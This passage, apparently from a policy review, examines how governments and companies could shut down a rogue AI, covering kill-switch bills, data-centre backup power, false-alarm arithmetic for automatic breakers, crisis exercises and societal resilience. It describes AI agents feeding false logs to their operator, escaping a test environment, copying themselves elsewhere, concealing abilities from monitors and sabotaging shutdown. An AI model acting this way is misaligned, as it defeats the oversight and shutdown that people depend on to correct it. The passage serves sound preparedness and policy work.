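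An order is therefore useless until someone has matched the incident to the right switch. Officials need to know the source of the trouble, the least disruptive action that would stop it, who can take that action, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. They could put together much of this before an emergency, starting with a list of telephone numbers. Gruetzemacher describes RAND's 2025 preparedness framework, by Somani and colleagues, as also emphasising organisational readiness and coordination among everyone who would have to respond.

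RAND's definition of loss of control is looser than the one from Bengio and colleagues because it doesn't require that regaining control be extremely costly. It covers cases where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. I think the looser definition is better for emergency planning, because by the time recovery is extremely costly, milder responses have probably failed.

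### A rogue agent in a rented data centre

Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on a middle range of cases, where the AI is moderately dangerous, runs on identifiable hardware, and has no developer able to switch it off. Legal limits matter more in these cases than in a civilisational emergency, where Colgan and colleagues expect that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, modifies it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring detects nothing. The original developer cannot stop the agent because the licence gives the developer no control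 over the modified agent or the hardware. Nobody can revoke all of the agent's credentials because nobody has a complete list of them.

The next step would be to ask the data-centre operator to shut the machines down. If the operator refuses, the realistic option is a court order. But US electricity law has no procedure for disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). Even a quick ruling could take a day, and in that time the one-terabyte AI from the earlier example could copy itself elsewhere about 11 times over a one-gigabit connection.

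This delay matters most in what Gruetzemacher calls the self-exfiltration window, the short period when a capable AI has escaped but still depends on a few identifiable computers. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown probably won't work on an agent that can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut an AI's power could fail. One is that officials may not be able to find the AI. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a model that only a few sites could train could run at many smaller, less visible ones. Another is that backup power could keep the AI running. Several of the remaining uncertainties are legal and institutional. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough, and that the grid is at best a weak backstop.

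On-site backup reportedly kept data centres running in two recent events that cut their grid connections, as it is designed to do. In Fairfax County, Virginia, facilities all switched to generators at once, and the grid operator and local utility scrambled to prevent widespread blackouts, according to Quartz (2026). ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* reports that a failed power line outside Washington led data centres to drop 3.1 gigawatts of demand in about 30 seconds, twice as much as in a similar event in 2024. Disconnecting many data centres at once to stop an AI could give the grid the same kind of shock while the AI kept running on backup power.

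During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to leave the grid and use their backup generators so that residents could run air conditioning, as Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*. This freed up grid power without stopping the computers.

Some new data centres hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that plan to use on-site power as their main supply. One small off-grid site in Virginia ran on diesel when it lost its gas turbines for 24 hours. An order to the utility would not cut power to a site like that, because someone would have to go inside or stop the fuel.

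The white paper examines only what US domestic law permits. It can't establish what frightened officials would do, or whether a utility would obey an order of doubtful legality. But legal uncertainty causes delay even if everyone eventually cooperates, and that delay may give an AI the time it needs.

### Laws and bills

California has moved towards requiring a kill switch but has not yet created a legal power to use one. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a state agency for recommendations by 16 November on possible changes to state law. One change would require frontier models to have a kill switch, and independent organisations would verify regularly that it works. Another would add a range of loss-of-control events to the incidents that companies must report. Newsom vetoed a kill-switch requirement in 2024,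 as Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

The schedule is slow compared with the forecasts. The agency has until 1 May 2027 under the same order to publish its criteria for the organisations that would do the verifying, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher sometime that year.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a more specific proposal in Congress on 23 July (Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, suspend particular users and shut the model down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these actions after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

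Any of these events could justify an order, provided that it happened outside structured testing:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

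A company that defied the order could owe up to $20 million a day. Any company that received one would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, which would not suspend the order, and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so a mistaken shutdown need not destroy the model.

This is much closer to a pre-committed mechanism than anything in California's order. Two of its triggers, sabotage and concealment, could also apply before anyone gets hurt. But the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. Companies would have 15 days to report one, whereas the attack on Hugging Face peaked in less than a week. A company could also avoid a violation by correcting a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it, which is a long time in an emergency.

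The exception for testing is also awkward, since the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. Lawyers could argue that the test no longer counted as structured testing once the agents escaped, but the dispute might not be settled by the time the order was needed. The draft is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

The bill would probably not help in the Brown scenario. It applies to companies that offer an AI to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The mid-sized firm would almost certainly earn less, while the original developer may well qualify but has no way to stop the agent. The Secretary could revise these definitions every year, which might fix part of the problem. But the bill's orders go to AI companies, and in this case the data centre and its internet carriers control the useful switches. Colgan and colleagues likewise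 complain that current proposals deal with who should decide but neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

Models with published weights are another gap, because a developer can shut down its own service but can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. When Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill this year, he cited unauthorised hacks (Lieu's office, 2026). Closed-weight models carried out those hacks, and such models stay on machines their developers can control.

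The bill was still in committee when Hall wrote about it in mid-September. Feldgoise and colleagues list further kill-switch proposals in both the House and the Senate. The White House prefers to cooperate with the industry. On 29 September it published an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

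Companies can build circuit-breakers without waiting for a law. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face break-in and aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would cover the top three rungs, where the company owns the switches. They would also allow a shutdown at 2 a.m. without a decision from the manager and the lawyer, at least in cases that OpenAI classes as severe.

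### The false-alarm problem

An automatic shutdown is only as good as its alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real loss of control on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A detector catches 90% of real cases and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of ordinary days. By Bayes' rule:

P(real, given an alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.9) / (0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.009

Only about 0.9% of alarms are real, or one for every 111 false alarms. The detector is quite accurate, but ordinary days far outnumber days with a real event. A false alarm would occur about once every three years, and a real event about once every 274 years.

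A shutdown that always works is worth its cost only if the loss it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is real, exceeds that cost. Here the loss has to be more than 112 times the cost. If the shutdown works only half the time, perhaps because of backup generators, the figure doubles to 224.

Improving the detector's sensitivity hardly helps. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal:

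| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real | Loss avoided must exceed the cost by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.9% | 112 |
| The detector catches every real case | 1.0% | 101 |
| False alarms fall from 0.1% to 0.001% of days | 47% | 2.1 |
| A second, independent detector of the same quality must agree | 89% | 1.1 |
| The daily risk rises to 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 2.1 |

Requiring a second detector to confirm an alarm lowers the share of real cases caught to 81%, and it works well only if the two detectors make mistakes independently. If one in ten of the first detector's false alarms also triggers the second, the chance that a joint alarm is real falls from 89% to 7.5%. An adversary could also exploit this requirement, since it has to fool only one of the two detectors to prevent a shutdown.

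The last row is a reason to let the trigger's threshold change with the circumstances. An alarm is more credible if other signs of danger have been accumulating, so a government could set a high threshold in quiet times and lower it when analysts raise their alert level. Companies could lower the threshold for a single model after a suspicious test result.

At 112 to 1, it makes sense to automate cheap responses but not expensive ones. Pausing one agent for an hour might cost $10,000, which would be worthwhile to avert $1.1 million in damage. Averting an incident at the bill's $100 million threshold would justify spending about $900,000. A national shutdown that cost $10 billion would have to avert more than $1.1 trillion in losses to be worthwhile. Gruetzemacher concludes, without the arithmetic, that circuit-breakers generally don't suit the widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure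 because a false alarm would do too much harm, and that people should first verify the threat with very high confidence.

Gruetzemacher allows one exception, which is that an automatic breaker with an extreme threshold might be better than no response if the AI has already damaged people's ability to respond. That seems right to me, but such a breaker would itself be extremely dangerous, and attackers would have a strong reason to try to trigger it.

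False alarms are also becoming more harmful. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is quickly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to protect against the risks. If a hospital or a power company cannot work without a model, shutting down the model also shuts down the service. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would partly address this by making the Secretary consider, when writing the rules, whether to require companies to be able to switch dependent services to a backup or to an earlier version of the model. The earlier version might share the newer one's faults, but keeping one ready would make shutdowns less harmful, whether or not the alarm was real.

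### Abuse of emergency powers

A government could use a kill switch against a company it dislikes, a foreign competitor or an AI service that its critics rely on. Some opponents think the switch is more dangerous than the AI, a position the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes in its title. The objection applies even if the government that creates the switch has good intentions, because a later government would inherit the power and a hacker might gain access to it.

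The usual reply is to make the triggers narrow and the decisions reviewable. The *AI Kill Switch Act* meets that standard unevenly. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage is a fairly clear test, although someone still has to show that the AI caused them. "A goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" is much broader. Models misunderstand their instructions every day, so an official looking for a pretext could probably find one. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects to kill-switch proposals more generally because it remains unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

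Review after an order is issued offers some protection. Under the bill, the Secretary must report every order to Congress, has five days to answer a company's request for reconsideration, and may have to defend the order in court. But if the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. The order also has no expiry date, and a company could lose most of its customers before a judge looked at the case.

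A narrow trigger might not cover a new kind of incident. One compromise would be to let officials act quickly on fairly broad grounds but have every shutdown order lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a court renewed it. This would limit the harm from a wrongful order and still give investigators three days to gather evidence when an order was justified. It works better for accidents than for an adversary, which could lie low until the order lapsed.

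### If there is no warning or no state

Without a warning, the only shutdown measures left are those that don't depend on one. Operators could stop their systems on a schedule and restart them from verified copies. This would interrupt an undetected agent on those machines, with predictable downtime, but it would not affect copies of the agent elsewhere.

If an AI's abilities leap suddenly, even a good alarm might not help. According to *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI*, the first AI to attempt a takeover after a fast leap would very likely succeed, because nobody could seriously oppose it. But abilities might also develop unevenly, leaving a dangerous AI with weaknesses people could exploit. For example, it might be excellent at hacking but poor at planning for its own shutdown. Emergency powers are useful mainly in this second case.

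Automatic triggers work best when a government exists but is paralysed, because nobody has to make a new decision. If the government has collapsed, the two lowest rungs of the ladder are mostly unavailable, because no one can compel a carrier or a utility to act. Developers and data-centre operators could still use their own switches. Nitzberg's chips would stop by themselves once the authorities' messages ceased, but this would also shut down the AI in hospitals and power stations when people were least able to manage without it.

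Capture of the switch is worse, because a regime, or an AI that controlled one, could then lawfully shut down every system except its own. Dividing the authority would make this harder. For example, the keep-alive signal could require approval from any three of five independent institutions, some of them in other countries, through the secret-sharing method described earlier. But ordinary AI services would then run only while at least three of the institutions kept agreeing, and a government that wanted the switch for its own protection might be unwilling to share it.

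## Exercises: what simulated crises have shown

A law can give officials the power to shut down an AI, but they still have to agree to use that power in time. The easiest way to find out how they might behave is to have them respond to a simulated emergency.

In a tabletop exercise, an organiser describes a crisis to a small group, gives each person a role and asks for decisions within a time limit. The organiser then reveals what happened next, and the group decides again. Afterwards, participants and observers review what went wrong. Borchers (2026) notes in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* that tabletop exercises take far less effort than technical exercises on simulated computer networks, and also suit people in less technical jobs, such as managers.

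The format has known weaknesses. According to *AgentBnB* (2025), which presents a browser-based alternative, fixed scripts make the crisis predictable, one person often has to play several roles, and organisers rarely write the lessons down in a usable form. Many exercises also overlook how much lawyers, executives and technical staff depend on one another, although real responses often fail at the points where these groups rely on each other.

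### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Each run lasted two hours, had two turns and required no preparation.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There are reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

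Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth run, which had no analysts. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. So only the fourth group looked much like a real committee.

The participants' biggest problem was attribution. They wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed:

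| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
| --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

A government that mobilised against China in the first turn would therefore need China's help in the second. Participants in all four runs thought it would be useful to set up a back channel to Beijing beforehand.

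They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Suppose the right targeted response gains 10 points, the wrong one loses 10, and the no-regret measures gain 3. If officials can do only one, a targeted response is better only when they are more than 65% sure who was responsible. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, so officials might have to wait some time to be that sure.

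Every group wanted to switch off the machines most at risk, but participants did not know which those were, how to reach the companies that ran them, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. With nothing better to go on, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using an electromagnetic pulse, which Vermeer considers extremely unlikely to work.

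Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on what civilians should do. Some participants thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the response.

By the end, participants had three main requests. The first was a way to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, probably in partnership with AI companies because most of the experts work there. They also wanted more resilient infrastructure, with backup systems and secure communications, and a detailed plan, made before a crisis, for finding compromised systems and shutting them down.

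These requests are good evidence that in 2025 the United States lacked what the participants asked for, since people who had held senior government jobs could not think of where to find it. They are much weaker evidence that what was requested would work. Many participants thought that responding to a rogue AI that had spread as far as the one in the scenario might be nearly impossible, but the scenario's designers had decided how far it would spread.

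Four runs can also miss many problems. Only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet connections that everyone was planning to use. If 30% of groups would notice a given problem, four independent runs have a 76% chance of exposing it, but if only 5% would, the chance is 19%. This is a reason to choose exercises that take little time and repeat them many times with different people. The four runs took about 100 hours of participants' time in total, so they did not have to reveal much to be worthwhile.

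### Exercises in Europe and inside AI companies

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The ministers had some influence over the makers of FlowGPT, but none over copies of the second model.

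The officials lost time they could have spent responding because they were debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine operational problem. They wanted governments to agree in advance on thresholds for escalation, which is the main idea behind a pre-committed mechanism. They also had no independent way to judge the model's risks, so they had to rely on the developer's assessment. Acting against that developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. A legal analysis would probably miss this obstacle, since the ministers might have all the authority they needed and still hesitate.

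The European and American exercises both used the same RAND method and involved cyberattacks, so their agreement about planning ahead is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. The RAND series has since moved on to other dangers. The scenario in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) was a biological crisis, and the proposals included better disease surveillance and early-warning systems.

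Most other exercises are hard to learn from because the organisers keep the details private. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported that US agencies held their first AI incident exercise with industry in June 2024, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, but did not disclose what incident they simulated. AI companies now rehearse too. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives were privately preparing for the political backlash after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises and said it did not treat the scenarios as inevitable, while Anthropic declined to comment.

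By Curi's account, this planning is mainly about educating members of Congress, because companies want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. That is a different purpose from learning how to stop one. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, compares this kind of planning to thirty years of warnings about "cyber doom", in which officials and journalists treated a frightening scenario as evidence that the threat was real. Lawson is right that an exercise provides no evidence about how likely its scenario is, so a two-hour robot insurgency exercise with 50 people does not change the probability s in the earlier formula. But an exercise can still reveal that nobody knows which machines to unplug, which would also matter in an ordinary cyberattack.

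### Crimson Contagion and the real pandemic

Nobody can compare an exercise about rogue AI with the real event, but we can make that comparison for a pandemic. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed one in August 2019, a few months before it had to respond to COVID-19.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) covers a four-day crisis simulation. In a functional exercise, unlike in a tabletop exercise, people work from their usual operations centres and follow their actual procedures. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part, along with many local health departments, tribal nations and companies. In the scenario, a new strain of bird flu had spread from China to Chicago and then across the United States, where it was forecast to cause 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths.

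Several of the problems that HHS identified reappeared in 2020:

- Participants disagreed about whether HHS led the whole response or only the medical part. HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used different information systems, and each sent its own briefings to the White House.
- HHS expected to need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and supplies, but a request to Congress could take two months or more to produce usable funds.
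- The country could not make enough masks, syringes or vaccines, and foreign factories would not be able to meet worldwide demand either.
- States did not know how to request supplies or whether they could redirect existing grants. Colorado asked during the exercise and never got an answer.

FEMA's review of its own work in 2020 found that poor communication between agencies had hampered planning and response, according to the Simons Center's *FEMA releases initial COVID-19 assessment* (2021). By the time FEMA released the review, COVID-19 had killed more than 370,000 Americans. The scenario's death toll was of the same order of magnitude, but its designers had just chosen a severe strain of flu, so the match was not a successful forecast.

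HHS identified the difficult questions better than it answered them. Participants were unsure whether the Stafford Act, the main law for releasing federal disaster money, applied to a disease, and HHS thought a nationwide emergency declaration under it was unlikely. President Trump did issue one, and major disaster declarations for every state and territory followed within weeks, as Lindsay and Painter recount in *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response*. The plans had also put HHS in charge with support from FEMA. FEMA notes that it took over coordinating federal operations on 18 March 2020, although it had never before worked on a national pandemic. Legal doubts that had confused people for four days in an exercise disappeared once a president decided to act. This is some reason to expect the same in an AI emergency, though it is less reassuring if the emergency lasts only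 a few days.

The exercise also began late, 47 days after the first US case, when the government had already declared a public health emergency and the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. So participants never had to decide whether ambiguous early reports justified drastic action. That decision may be the most important one in an AI incident that could spread in hours.

Crimson Contagion came too late to show whether exercises improve a response. HHS's head of preparedness signed the covering message for its findings on 9 December 2019, about six weeks before the first confirmed US case of COVID-19. The 2022 mpox outbreak is a fairer test of whether HHS learns from experience. Officials in 14 states and localities told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, about problems with communication, vaccines and tests that resembled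 those in earlier emergencies. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2024), GAO blames this partly on HHS having no department-wide programme for identifying and fixing such problems. By January 2026, HHS had written procedures for one but had not yet shown GAO the results of using them.

Better follow-up may therefore be worth more than extra exercises. Suppose an exercise has a 50% chance of exposing a fatal gap in a plan, and the agency fixes 10% of the gaps it learns about. The chance that the gap gets fixed is 5%. Adding a second, independent exercise raises that chance to 7.5%, while running only one exercise but fixing 20% of known gaps raises it to 10%.

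### Preparedness scores

The 2019 Global Health Security Index scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. It rated the United States and the United Kingdom the two best-prepared countries. The rankings correlated little with what happened in the pandemic. *Casualties of preparedness* argues that better indicators and more data would not have helped, because the underlying idea of preparedness was too narrowly technical. *Explaining covid-19 performance* similarly argues that the Index correctly rated the world as a whole as poorly prepared but overlooked politics, social conditions and the role of civil society.

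The simplest comparisons are unfair to the Index because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations and count deaths more completely. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. They divided each country's estimated excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) by the number it would have had with US death rates at each age. A country with 15,000 excess deaths, where US rates implied 10,000, had a ratio of 1.5.

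Before the age adjustment, countries with higher scores had slightly more excess deaths (a correlation of 0.11, not clearly different from zero). Afterwards they had fewer, with a correlation of −0.39. Squaring that figure gives the share of the variation between countries that the score accounts for, about 15%. The individual parts of the Index varied enormously:

| Part of the Index | Correlation with the death ratio | Share of variation |
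| --- | --- | --- |
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 | 36% |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 | 14% |
| National emergency preparedness plan | −0.23 | 5% |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 (not clearly different from zero) | 1.5% |

These correlations do not adjust for national income, so wealth may explain part of the advantage of effective governments. The overall result also disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Their main analysis used the 2021 edition of the Index, so it is a poor test of what the 2019 scores could have predicted. Several of the researchers had also worked on an earlier defence of the Index by its own experts. In that defence, as summarised on the GHS Index website, the experts said that no country was adequately prepared and that some built up capacity during the pandemic.

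Even so, the weak result for exercises suggests that they shouldn't count as preparedness in themselves, since a country can hold them without fixing the problems they expose. The table is also discouraging for plans that have to work without a functioning state, because the quality of the government seems to matter far more than whether it has rehearsed.

### Unscripted opponents and missing institutions

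In Robot Insurgency, the second-turn briefing had the agents spreading around the world no matter what the participants decided in the first turn. The exercise could therefore show what people wanted to do, but not which choice would have worked. A human expert playing the AI could react to the group's decisions, though the AI would then be only as clever as the expert.

Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with changes, such as giving participants a way to attribute the attack quickly or assuming better-protected infrastructure. If only some groups had the new capability, organisers could measure how long each group took to agree and how often it blamed the wrong attacker. The results would be evidence about decision-making, though the script would still determine whether anyone survived.

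The scenario also keeps the government intact. Participants assume that politics and technology are much as they are today. Someone convenes the meeting, experts brief the participants, and a week later reliable investigators explain who was responsible. These things might not happen if officials were dead, cut off or working for the other side.

Organisers can simulate some of these losses. Because the Crimson Contagion scenario required social distancing, a White House group held its emergency meeting online. The technology worked, but state and federal bodies had trouble keeping up their normal operations with staff at home. A harsher exercise could remove half of the participants without warning, cut the telephones, or deliver two contradictory orders that both appear to come from the president. This would show whether the remaining participants knew what to do and had the keys and fuel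 they needed. But they would know the crisis was simulated, so the exercise would be a poor guide to how they would behave if their families were in danger.

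## Observed disruptions: societal resilience under real strain

Real disruptions can show what an exercise can't, such as how long repairs take and which backups fail. They matter here because one family of bets is meant to limit the damage if dangerous AI spreads.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a framework for this approach. Most AI safety measures change what AI systems can do or who can use them, and the researchers expect such measures to weaken as AI gets cheaper. One estimate put the computing cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Small teams can also cheaply remove the safeguards from models they download.

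Bernardi and colleagues assume that an AI capability exists and that certain people have it, and ask what society can still do. In their account, someone uses the AI dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Society can *avoid* the dangerous use, *defend* against the initial harm or *remedy* the wider damage.

Suppose a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are messages tailored to trick particular people, and sends them to the staff of an arms manufacturer:

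- **Avoid:** The manufacturer makes its employees' names and contact details harder to find, so the criminal has fewer people to target.
- **Defend:** It trains staff to spot fake messages and installs software that flags them. Only a few people can open sensitive files, and they need a colleague's approval.
- **Remedy:** The criminal gets in anyway and sells the files to a foreign state. The manufacturer had planted false documents among them, so the state can't be sure which designs are real.

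If each step halves the expected damage, the three together reduce it to an eighth. But if AI also makes such attacks ten times as common, the total damage is still 25% higher than before.

The framework is less helpful for loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual version, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems more efficient. One remedy they propose is that government agencies strip harmful AI decision-makers of their power, much as antitrust agencies act against companies that hurt consumers. This remedy would work only while people still controlled the agencies.

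Adaptation also takes time. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the researchers, gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving all helped, but people had already been driving for more than half a century when the decline began. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they work. They acknowledge that AI may create problems faster than society can adapt, and that some of the damage could be irreversible. This kind of resilience therefore depends more on society continuing to function than a stockpile or a backup generator does.

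### Attempts to measure resilience

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess how well a country could withstand AI-related shocks. It sorts indicators into three groups. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. *Coping capacity* covers what a country can draw on immediately after a shock, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures, such as security standards and training.

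The researchers applied the framework to Australia, and some of the indicators conflicted. One international index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. The Global Health Security Index ranked the capacity of its health system fifth in the world, but Australia has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6. Other measures were makeshift. The researchers used the number of software developers on GitHub as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals, and they had Claude grade the national health plan for chemical, biological and nuclear incidents against a NATO standard, which resulted in a B−.

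Without a baseline or figures for other countries, Gandhi and colleagues could not tell whether Australia was resilient enough. They also relied heavily on the Global Health Security Index, which explained little of the difference in how countries fared during COVID-19. They left out loss of control because nobody had yet defined it in a way that would let them assess how well a society could deal with it.

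*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies. A company that builds AI agents into critical infrastructure makes society more vulnerable to the agents' failure, but it can add coping capacity by giving customers tools to detect failures and recover from them. The researchers tested their method on Microsoft's public documents, which can show what tools the company offers but not how well they would work in an emergency.

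Bengio and colleagues concluded in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI resilience efforts are "uneven and largely untested". Their examples include the screening of synthetic DNA orders, protocols for responding to cyberattacks, and media literacy programmes. Funding and data collection had increased since January 2025, but this work was still preliminary.

### Resilience as national strategy

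Two RAND papers argue that resilience is also in a country's competitive interest. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that some accidents are "normal", or inevitable, in a complex system with tightly connected parts, because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine. Jackson expects the use of AI agents to cause such accidents regularly, so the country that gains most may not be the one that gets advanced AI first.

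Suppose the leading country gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 90 to accidents and misuse, a net gain of 10. A rival starts three years later but has 5% lower costs, so it gains 14.5 a year. It begins 30 units behind and overtakes the leader in less than seven years. If the leader's costs are 102 instead of 90, the leader loses 2 units a year while the rival still gains about 3. (Jackson's own example also uses a 5% advantage, but the other numbers here are only illustrations.)

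Jackson's practical suggestions are mostly "firebreaks" that stop a failure from spreading, and ways to manage without AI. A company could limit how many orders an AI agent can place in an hour. Someone who lets an agent manage their money could keep a second account that it can't access, and a utility could stay able to run its equipment by hand. But companies may underinvest in such protection if they expect failures at less careful firms to reach them anyway.

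*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled military threats, rather than try to win the race to artificial general intelligence or slow it down. The strategy draws on the ideas that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It could conflict with emergency shutdown plans, because a data centre that can survive a foreign attack is also harder to switch off if the AI inside it goes rogue. Backup generators, for example, already make data centres harder to shut down.

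### Two large outages

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. Its software tried to read a 21st value from a list that had only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers that had installed it could not start normally to receive a correction. Technicians had to repair them by hand, often one at a time.

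Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but these included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Gandhi and colleagues cite losses of more than A$1 billion in Australia alone. Six days after the update, CrowdStrike's chief executive reported that more than 97% of the company's Windows sensors were back online.

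The other outage began at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. The voltage on the Spanish grid had risen too high. Power plants disconnected, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more plants to disconnect. In five seconds, Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of supply, around 60% of what it was using. Trains stopped, mobile networks failed as their batteries ran down, and hospitals switched to generators.

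Engineers restarted the grid with hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, and Spain also drew electricity from France and Morocco. Portugal's transmission network was working again shortly after midnight, and Spain's by about 4 a.m., less than 16 hours after the collapse.

These recoveries are encouraging. Two countries restored power to more than 50 million people overnight. The computers took longer because people had to repair so many of them by hand, even though the faulty update was available for little more than an hour. Recovery time therefore depends partly on how many separate repairs people have to make, which is a reason to worry about an attack that damages millions of devices instead of a few important ones.

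Both recoveries also depended on systems that were still working. More than 99% of Windows computers never crashed, so technicians could look up instructions and companies could keep communicating. France had power to spare because the blackout hardly crossed the border.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

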